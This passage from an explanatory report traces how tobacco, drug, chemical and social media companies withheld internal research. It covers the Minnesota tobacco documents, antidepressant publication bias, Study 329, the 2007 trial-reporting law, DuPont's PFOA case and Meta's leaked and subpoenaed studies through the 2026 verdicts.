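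The privilege has a legitimate purpose. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that clients need to speak frankly to their lawyers if the lawyers are to help them obey the law, and McDermott, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, cites that ruling in defending the privilege. But a study of what smoke does to lungs is not a request for legal advice. In Kessler's case, the companies withdrew many of their privilege claims after the government challenged them, and the court rejected others. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *RICO Privilege Downgrades Collection* holds both sets of documents.

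### How Minnesota got the documents

Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, but Walburn says the companies produced almost no internal documents before the 1980s. Lawsuits in that decade brought out about 1.7 million pages. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry in August 1994 and obtained about 35 million pages over the next four years.

The companies' lawyers resisted the document requests, claiming not to understand phrases such as "smoking and health". The documents they did hand over included thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. Minnesota's most useful early victory was getting the indexes that the companies' lawyers had made of their own files. Getting them took 16 months and eight orders from the trial court, and the industry appealed unsuccessfully as far as the US Supreme Court. With the indexes, Minnesota's lawyers could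 see which documents existed and decide which ones to request and which privilege claims to challenge.

An index is no help in recovering documents that have been destroyed. Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, wrote a note about shipping documents to a company laboratory in Cologne, Germany, and destroying important letters sent to his home. When Minnesota's lawyers questioned him about it, he invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination. In the later federal case, a judge found that eleven Philip Morris executives had violated her order to preserve documents. She barred them from testifying and fined the company $2.75 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

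The Minnesota courts ordered the companies to hand over about 40,000 documents that they had withheld as privileged. Judges found that many of these contained science rather than legal advice. Others fell under the *crime-fraud exception*, which removes the privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud. Minnesota's lawyers received the documents when the trial was nearly over.

The public still could not read much of what the plaintiffs had. The US government's *Amicus Brief of the United States in Support of Release of Documents* asked the Minnesota court to release documents and lists of privileged papers that the companies had produced but nobody outside the case had seen.

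### The settlements, the archive and the 2006 judgment

The Minnesota case settled on 8 May 1998, just before the jury was due to deliberate. The companies agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. They also had to give the public ten years of access to two document depositories, in Minnesota and in Guildford, England, as *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco* notes. In November 1998 the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which required them to put the documents online and keep adding to them until 2010.

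The archive at the University of California San Francisco began in 1994, when someone sent Stanton Glantz, a cardiologist there, confidential papers from Brown & Williamson. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had copied about 4,000 pages at a law firm working for the company. Glantz deposited the papers in the university library, and the university won the lawsuit that followed, according to *The move to open*. The library later built a searchable online collection from the millions of pages released through the settlements. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* puts the total from all tobacco lawsuits at more than 47 million pages and describes the record as incomplete because the companies had destroyed documents.

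Researchers can use an open archive to answer questions that no plaintiff asked. Kelley Lee and Jeff Collin, who study public health, compared British American Tobacco's papers in Guildford with official cigarette import figures and found evidence of large-scale smuggling into China.

The federal government sued the tobacco industry in September 1999 under a racketeering law written for organised crime. Judge Kessler heard the case without a jury and relied heavily on the companies' own documents. In August 2006 she ruled that they had deceived the public for more than 50 years and had suppressed research. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, she found that the government had failed to show that the companies deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

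Kessler also ordered the companies to publish statements correcting what they had told smokers. After years of appeals, the statements first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, as *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* records. That was 11 years after her ruling and 18 years after the government sued.

Some material stayed hidden even in this case. The public version of the US Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003) redacts information the companies had marked as confidential. Years later the companies were still withholding drafts of their presentations to a committee that advised the government on less harmful tobacco products, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*.

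### What the documents added to the published research

Researchers could find an association between tobacco money and favourable conclusions without reading the companies' files. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors rated each article's quality and classified its conclusion without knowing who had written it or the purpose of the comparison. Barnes and Bero separately classified the authors by whether they had received tobacco industry funding or taken part in industry-sponsored activities.

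Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Authors with industry ties had written 29 of these (74%). Among all reviews by authors with industry ties, 94% found no harm, compared with 13% of the other reviews. Affiliation was the only factor that predicted the conclusion after Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, topic, year and peer review.

The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors affiliated with the industry were 88 times more likely than others to find no harm. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when an outcome is common. Reviews by affiliated authors found no harm 94% of the time, compared with 13% for other reviews, which is only about seven times as often. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, because only two affiliated reviews found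 harm. Even so, the gap is very large. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so most readers could not allow for it. Researchers have since found a funding effect in medicine too, though usually a much smaller one.

This kind of comparison cannot show whether funding and conclusions go together because the industry influenced its authors or because it picked authors who already agreed with it. It also leaves out research that was never published. The internal documents were far more useful on both points.

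Some of the documents are direct evidence of intent. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch reproduces from Kessler's opinion, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Others show how companies chose and shaped projects. The 16 Cities Study, which measured people's exposure to smoke at home and at work, gave the industry an argument against workplace smoking bans. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* (Richard Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006) traced the study's origins through internal documents. R.J. Reynolds had initiated it and kept substantial control of it, as part of a plan to block a federal rule on smoke in workplaces.

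The published analysis had combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, argue that the same data, properly analysed, imply that smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people who live with smokers. A statistician with the data could have found that flaw, but finding out why the company commissioned the work required access to its files.

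Files can also reveal who wrote a paper. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* used court testimony and company documents to show that the company had written reports published under other names.

Unpublished results are the hardest for outsiders to detect. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, two scientists at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug may be addictive. The company made them withdraw a paper that a journal had already accepted, so no survey of published papers could have included the experiment. Philip Morris closed their laboratory in 1984, and DeNoble told Congress about these events ten years later. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Judge Kessler's Findings* notes that Kessler found the companies had suppressed research data on addiction.

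### What it took to open the files

Lawyers began to sue only after large numbers of smokers and asbestos workers had fallen ill, and the documents still came out slowly. The Minnesota depository opened to the public 44 years after the first smoker's lawsuit.

Most individual smokers could not afford to see a lawsuit through. In 1988 a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company had won its cases by making its opponents spend all their money, a strategy he credited to General Patton. Protective orders added to the cost by preventing plaintiffs' lawyers from sharing what they had found, so each new plaintiff had to start again. Minnesota, by contrast, had a large insurer on its side and a law firm whose senior lawyers could spend years reading the documents page by page.

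The documents won in litigation became public because Hubert Humphrey III, Minnesota's attorney general, insisted on their release as a condition of settling. The other states then extended this requirement. Companies outside those agreements did not have to open their files. One was Japan Tobacco, which was not a party to the Master Settlement Agreement and had never lost a case or paid to settle one. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* counts 24 lawsuits involving Japan Tobacco by May 2008, compared with 3,329 against British American Tobacco by the end of 2007.

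## Medicines and chemicals: duties to register and report, 1976 to the present

The cigarette companies' files became public decades late because it took lawsuits to release them. Drug and chemical companies must by law report certain findings even if nobody sues. In the United States, a drug company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it begins any trial it will rely on to get a medicine approved. Researchers can therefore count how many of these trials were never published, which nobody can do for tobacco research. Chemical manufacturers have had a looser duty since 1976. They must report evidence of a substantial risk once they have it, but they don't have to disclose which studies they are running.

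### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files and in print

For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues collected the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, they used copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They then looked for a journal article about each trial and, if they found none, asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter.

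A company cannot easily skew the FDA's judgement of a trial, because it has to say in advance which result is the main one, the *primary outcome*, and later hand over the raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyse themselves. The table compares the FDA's judgements with what the journals published.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
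|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read all the journal articles would have found that 48 of 51 trials (94%) favoured the drug, but according to the FDA, 38 of 74 (51%) did. The 11 articles in the fourth column each highlighted a favourable result other than the primary outcome. Nine left out the primary outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence.

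The drugs beat placebo in the FDA's data, but by less than in the journals. Turner and his co-authors measured the benefit as an effect size, which compares the gap between the drug and placebo groups with the usual variation between patients. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The published benefit was larger for each of the 12 drugs, by 11% to 69%.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Rejection by journals is a poor explanation for the nine articles without a primary outcome, because whoever wrote them left it out. Antidepressants may also be an unusually bad case. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* applied the same method to 24 trials of schizophrenia drugs and found only four unpublished. Three of the four were not positive, but with so few trials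 the link between outcome and publication was not statistically significant.

### What sponsorship does to published results

Most researchers don't have access to a regulator's files, so they compare published studies by who paid for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The gap was far wider in the reviews of passive smoking, and writing a review leaves more room for opinion than reporting a single trial.

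The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at randomly assigning patients to groups and following them up, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, with a risk ratio of 0.83. Cochrane's reviewers infer an industry bias that these standard checks miss. A company could, for example, compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's drug. It could also choose to fund trials of drugs that are likely to work, which would produce the same pattern without making any single trial unsound. The pooled ratios can't separate these explanations.

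Sponsored studies are well established to be more likely than other studies to report that a drug works, but their effect on safety findings is largely unmeasured. Only four papers compared how often the two groups reported favourable results on harms. The risk ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report favourable safety results anywhere from about a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often.

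More recent trials show a similar gap in efficacy. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of the trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. There is an exception in animal research. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analysed 49 experiments with these cholesterol drugs and found larger benefits in those without industry funding. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials has good reason to want accurate results from its animal tests, because optimistic ones could cost it a lot of money. It has less reason to want accuracy when the results are for doctors choosing what to prescribe.

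### Study 329 and the register that followed

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold in the United States as Paxil, in a trial of 275 depressed adolescents. The trial, known as Study 329, compared paroxetine with an older drug, imipramine, and with a placebo. Paroxetine failed on the primary outcomes. A 1998 internal memo warned that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work in this group. In 2001 an article in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* nonetheless called paroxetine safe and effective for ages 12 to 18.

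Documents about how the article was written later became public through litigation. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft and was acknowledged in small print for "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use the FDA had never approved. The authors have denied that the article was ghostwritten (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025).

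In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for "repeated and persistent fraud", using the leaked memo as evidence. The suit alleged that the company had suppressed data from at least four trials in adolescents (Dyer, 2004, *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*). GSK paid $2.5 million to settle. It called the charges "unfounded" and said it settled to avoid a long and costly case (Fox News, *GlaxoSmithKline settles Paxil related suit*).

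GSK had a better defence than the cigarette companies. Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005), a law firm's newsletter, points out that the company had given the FDA the results of all its paediatric trials and had presented its negative and inconclusive results at medical conventions. British and American regulators advised doctors against prescribing paroxetine to under-18s in June 2003, a year before Spitzer sued. But that was five years after the memo, and until then doctors who relied on journals had seen only the favourable article.

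The settlement, the New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, required GSK to post online a summary of every study it sponsored that finished after 27 December 2000, along with older ones that mattered to doctors' decisions about drugs it was still promoting. For a drug already on sale, GSK had to post the summary within ten months of the end of the study. New York could ask for full reports and raw data at random, and GSK's chief legal officer had to certify compliance every year for ten years. The company also had to advertise the register in seven medical journals, including the one that had published Study 329.

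It is hard to say whether GSK's register was compelled. The company itself announced it on 18 June 2004, 16 days after New York sued. The settlement added deadlines, spot checks and a named person who had to sign. It also went further than the drug industry's trade association wanted, according to Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*. In Britain, prosecutors investigated whether GSK had been slow to tell the regulator about paroxetine's risks to under-18s. They dropped the case in 2008 because the law at the time was too weak for a realistic chance of conviction.

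Outside researchers soon used the register to study GSK's drugs. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of the company's diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), many of them found on the register, and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The FDA added a prominent warning that year and restricted the drug in 2010, but lifted the restrictions in 2013 after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the risk. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used GSK's postings to assess paroxetine on a complete set of the company's trials, published and unpublished.

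The New York case also made the full reports of the paediatric trials public. *Restoring Study 329* (2015) reanalysed the trial and found that scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo, differences that could easily be due to chance. It also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour in the paroxetine group. The full reports alone would not have been enough to establish this. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting* explains that the researchers saw the original case forms for 34% of the participants and could therefore correct labels such as "mood lability" where the more serious "suicidality" belonged. A summary on a public register uses the company's labels, so readers cannot make such corrections from it.

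Disclosure has had little effect on the 2001 article. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including charges that it promoted paroxetine for children and failed to report safety data on rosiglitazone to the FDA. The journal added its first warning to the article in September 2025, soon after a lawyer sued to have it retracted. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, while the journal's own review was still open, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). Other publications had cited the article 451 times by October 2025.

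### The 2007 law

Congress had already ordered a public register in 1997, for trials of drugs for serious diseases. The government launched it as ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but few companies used it until the editors of leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) note in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that registrations rose by 73% in five months of 2005. The editors had no legal power to require registration, but companies and their researchers wanted to publish in these journals.

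The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 widened the duty and added results. It covers most controlled trials of drugs and devices that the FDA regulates, apart from the earliest small studies. The sponsor, or a lead researcher whom the sponsor designates, has to do two things:

1. Register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, stating its design and primary outcome.
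2. Post the results within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, including tables of the harms that patients suffered.

A company can postpone reporting the results by up to two more years while it seeks approval for a new product or a new use. Since 2017 the rules have also covered products that the FDA never approves, and they require sponsors to post the trial's protocol. Anyone who breaks the law risks a fine of $10,000, plus another $10,000 for each day the violation continues beyond 30 days after a formal notice. Congress later linked these amounts to inflation. The government can also withhold grants.

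The duties to register and to report work together because outsiders can see from a registration that a finding exists or soon will. A company that stays silent can therefore no longer appear to have nothing to report.

### Who complied

Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the 2017 rules and published their findings in *The Lancet* in 2020. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials (41%) and had posted them at all for 2,686 (64%). Compliance had not improved since the middle of 2018. Companies did considerably better than universities and hospitals, and organisations that ran many trials did much better than those that ran few. Much of the failure is therefore probably due more to a lack of staff to fill in the forms than to a desire to hide results, although DeVito and his colleagues did not measure motives.

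The agencies in charge hardly used their powers. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law, and until then it had not fined anyone. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 of more than $5 billion in uncollected fines, but this was the total the law would have allowed, and the FDA never assessed it. The same year, the health department's inspector general examined a sample of trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that about half had missed the reporting deadline or never reported. The NIH had kept giving new grants to some of the researchers responsible.

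Mild pressure worked well when the FDA tried it. The agency sends sponsors a preliminary letter before a formal notice, and most of the few dozen that had received such a letter by 2021 then posted their results. The government also misread the law, and for a decade it exempted many trials from reporting results. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that it should have required results from trials that finished before the 2017 rules took effect if the FDA approved the product afterwards.

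### Whether registration changed what reached print

In a 2022 study, Turner and colleagues repeated their earlier comparison on 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, they published seven (47%) as negative, up from 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published, and the other two appeared only in a combined article that used a different statistical method and reported a benefit. The published articles exaggerated the newer drugs' effect size by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs.

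In the paper's list of trials, eight of the 15 negative trials had a number in a public register, and all eight were published in some form, six of them as plainly negative. Of the seven without a number, six were never published. This is consistent with registration making trials harder to hide. But five of those six tested a single drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect one product's history. Turner and his colleagues think the new policies played a major part in the improvement, but they accept that lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants might have brought it about anyway.

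Readers may not learn that a trial was negative even when a journal publishes it. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials, including the 74 in the 2008 study. Journals published fifteen of the negative trials with their unfavourable main result intact. Many doctors read only the abstract, and in five of those fifteen the abstract concluded that the treatment worked.

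Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported a larger change in 2015, after studying 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). All the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had registered their primary outcome in advance. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure of heart health, which researchers in the earlier period could have presented as the main result.

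Other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and researchers may have found the easiest gains first. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out two other explanations, since the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and industry co-funding made no difference to the results. They could not separate the effect of registration from the passage of time, because all of the later trials had registered and none of the earlier ones had. A public agency paid for these trials, so the study also provides little evidence about companies hiding results. It is better evidence that researchers of all kinds will pick the most flattering outcome if nobody makes them choose beforehand.

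### The duty to report chemical risks

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical in the United States to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. They do not have to report information they know the EPA already has. The EPA first interpreted "immediately" as within 15 working days and has allowed 30 calendar days since 2003. The duty covers unpublished studies, workers' medical records and measurements of pollution, and it has no end date.

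This duty is written more broadly than the drug law, which covers only formal trials, but in practice it depends on the company's opinion of its own evidence. The FDA knows that a trial is under way before anyone has seen the result, whereas the EPA generally learns of a study only after the manufacturer has decided that it points to a substantial risk. If the manufacturer decides otherwise, it has nothing to report.

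The EPA found out how much companies had held back when it offered them an amnesty, the Compliance Audit Program, in 1991. A company that joined agreed to search its old files and submit whatever it should have reported. It paid a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each study of effects on people and $6,000 for each study of any other kind, up to a total of $1 million. The ordinary maximum was $25,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a single study withheld for ten years. More than 100 companies joined and submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports.

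The cap mattered as much as the discount. A company with only animal studies to submit would reach the $1 million cap at its 167th study and pay nothing for the rest. This encouraged companies to submit everything in their files, and some probably included studies that no court would have made them report. The total therefore overstates how many serious warnings they had withheld. Even so, the law had been in force for 14 years when the EPA made its offer, and companies still had thousands of studies that they would rather pay a penalty for than keep withholding.

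### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that persists in the body for years, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 3M, which supplied the chemical, told DuPont that it had caused eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont tested pregnant workers and found that PFOA had passed from a mother to her baby. In 1984 it also began testing tap water near the plant. In 1991 it set an internal safety limit of one part per billion for drinking water and found about three times that much in one local supply. DuPont did not report these findings to the EPA under section 8(e), even during the amnesty.

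The evidence came out through a lawsuit that Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cows were dying and whose land lay next to a DuPont landfill, filed in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained more than 100,000 pages in discovery, and in March 2001 he sent the EPA a long letter with the most important documents attached. DuPont asked a federal court to stop him from giving the government what he had found, but the court refused. If the court had agreed, the EPA might have waited even longer for evidence that the law had entitled it to since 1981.

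The EPA brought its case in 2004. DuPont denied breaking the law, arguing that nothing it knew showed that PFOA harmed people. It could argue this because the duty to report depends on whether evidence "reasonably supports" a conclusion. The company settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a penalty of $10.25 million and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called the penalty the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case, but DuPont was selling roughly $1 billion of products made with PFOA each year.

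To settle the residents' class-action lawsuit, DuPont agreed to fund a panel of independent scientists, who used health data from about 69,000 people. By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,500 injury claims, about 40 times the cost of the 2005 settlement with the EPA.

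DuPont could break the reporting law for 20 years at little risk. It did not have to register its blood and water tests, so the EPA did not know what to ask for. No inspector compared the company's files with its reports, and the likely fine was small compared with the sales that a warning would have endangered. The drug law fixes the first weakness by requiring registration, which is why proposals to register AI evaluations before developers run them borrow from it. But under the drug law, a third of results still go unposted when nobody enforces the deadline.

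Even when chemical companies report risks, the public may not find out. In November 2021 *The Intercept* reported that the EPA had received at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports since January 2019 but had posted only one in its public database. The agency said it lacked the staff and money to process them, and it resumed posting reports in 2022.

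## Social media companies: leaked and subpoenaed research, 2021 to 2026

Social media companies constantly survey and experiment on their users, but no American law makes them register these studies or report worrying results, as drug and chemical companies must. Most of what outsiders know about the research concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021. They learned it from documents that employees copied or that plaintiffs obtained through discovery.

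### The documents Frances Haugen took

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. She gave them to Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them that September. According to *Meta, YouTube negligence* in the Hindustan Times, the documents showed that the company had studied Instagram's effects on young users for at least three years, using focus groups, diaries and large surveys. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram.

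The 13% is a share of the teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, so if one teenager in ten had them, the 13% would amount to 1.3% of all teenagers. The surveys recorded what teenagers believed had caused their feelings, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Four months before the leak, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small". After the leak, Meta released some of the slides with notes that played down the findings. The researchers' reactions became public years later in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that school districts filed in a federal lawsuit against Meta and other platforms. One researcher wrote that the company was "absolutely throwing us under the bus". Another accepted that Meta had to dispute the claim that Instagram caused harm, but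 asked why it was so hard to take responsibility inside the company for users' bad experiences.

### Project Mercury

Researchers need an experiment to find out whether a platform causes harm. In late 2019, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to design one, code-named Project Mercury. They planned to ask a randomly chosen group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual. They would use surveys, platform logs and data from people's phones to compare the two groups' well-being, news reading, political polarisation and social lives. According to the plaintiffs' brief, the researchers thought their design was much better than those of outside studies.

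In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The brief's description of the pilot omits the size of these effects and the number of participants. Meta ended the project and never published the result. Internally, it blamed participants' answers on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether that could explain the whole effect, and a researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that, if the results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that had kept quiet about cigarettes.

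Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Fast Company reports his more specific objection, that the study failed to overcome "expectation effects". This is a real weakness because participants, unlike those in a blinded drug trial, know whether they have quit Facebook. Someone who has read that Facebook makes people unhappy may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly.

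But every study that asks people to give up a platform has this problem, so Meta's researchers could have foreseen it when they chose the design. They could also have asked participants beforehand what they expected and checked whether only those who expected to feel better did. Meta could have published the pilot with a warning about its limits.

Outside researchers have found similar effects. Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American elections, and reported in 2020 that the participants' well-being improved slightly. Meta later worked with academics on a much larger experiment around the 2020 election. Results published in 2025 showed small average improvements in emotional state, of 0.06 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram. As with the early tobacco research, the public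 could learn roughly what the company had found without learning that its own staff had found it.

The school districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked whether the company could determine if increased use by teenage girls correlated with signs of depression, and asked the same about anxiety. Meta answered "No" to both questions. The pilot doesn't clearly contradict that answer, because the brief does not describe it as a study of teenage girls. Meta's earlier surveys come closer to contradicting it, since they asked teenagers about Instagram and their moods, but they recorded opinions about a link rather than measuring one.

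When the brief became public in November 2025, its supporting documents were still sealed. Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". The court released more documents over the following months. *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* (Duffy, 2026) describes a proposal from autumn 2018 for a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Employees suggested inviting outside experts, but worried that one of them, the technology critic Tristan Harris, might recommend changes that Facebook's product teams would refuse to make. Meta never carried out the audit. It says other research on the subject led to parental controls and safer default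 settings for teenagers.

| Date | Research | How it came out | Years until public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Proposed audit of "addictive" features | Court documents, February 2026 | 7 |
| 2019 | Surveys of Instagram users' bad experiences | Haugen's leak, 2021 | 2 |
| 2020 | Project Mercury pilot | Plaintiffs' brief, November 2025 | 5 |
| 2022 | Survey of mental health clinicians | Plaintiffs' brief, November 2025 | 3 |
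| 2023 | Study following 4,000 teenagers | Plaintiffs' brief, November 2025 | 2 |

These delays are much shorter than those for the tobacco documents, but a teenager can start and finish secondary school in the time Project Mercury took to become public.

### The verdicts of 2026

The first of more than 1,500 lawsuits by individuals went to trial in Los Angeles in January 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, said that using Instagram and YouTube from a young age had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. Most of the internal documents the jury saw came from Meta, and many concerned its strategy rather than its research on harm. One read: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." A 2015 review had found four million children under 13 on Instagram, which doesn't allow them accounts.

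In March the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent, that their negligence had harmed Kaley, and that they had failed to warn users about risks they knew of. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The punitive award required a finding of "malice, oppression or fraud", but the jury did not have to decide whether any particular study was sound. The jurors were not unanimous, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta says that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

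A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta misled people about young users' safety and ordered it to pay $375 million. A judge later added $567 million for a teen mental health fund and ordered new safeguards (The Indian Express, *Meta misled users about Facebook data practices, New Mexico jury finds*). In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle child safety claims by nearly all the other states. Florida was the only other state that refused to sign (CBS News, *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case*). The largest penalty, $25 billion, came from a separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation, not research on harm to children (Boston 25 News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

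### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

In September 2025 four current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about children's safety in virtual reality. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) summarises their allegations. Staff had worried since 2017 that children were lying about their age to use Meta's headsets. The employees said that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, said a manager told him to delete a recording in which a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother in virtual reality.

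Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. American law requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal information from a child under 13, so deleting a recording can be the lawful thing to do. But a company can comply and still keep an anonymous note that a child reported sexual advances. Whether Meta kept such notes is disputed, and outsiders cannot check a deleted recording.

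The evidence about lawyers' advice is stronger in another case, because judges have read it. The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, and Meta handed over four internal documents, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes their contents. In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

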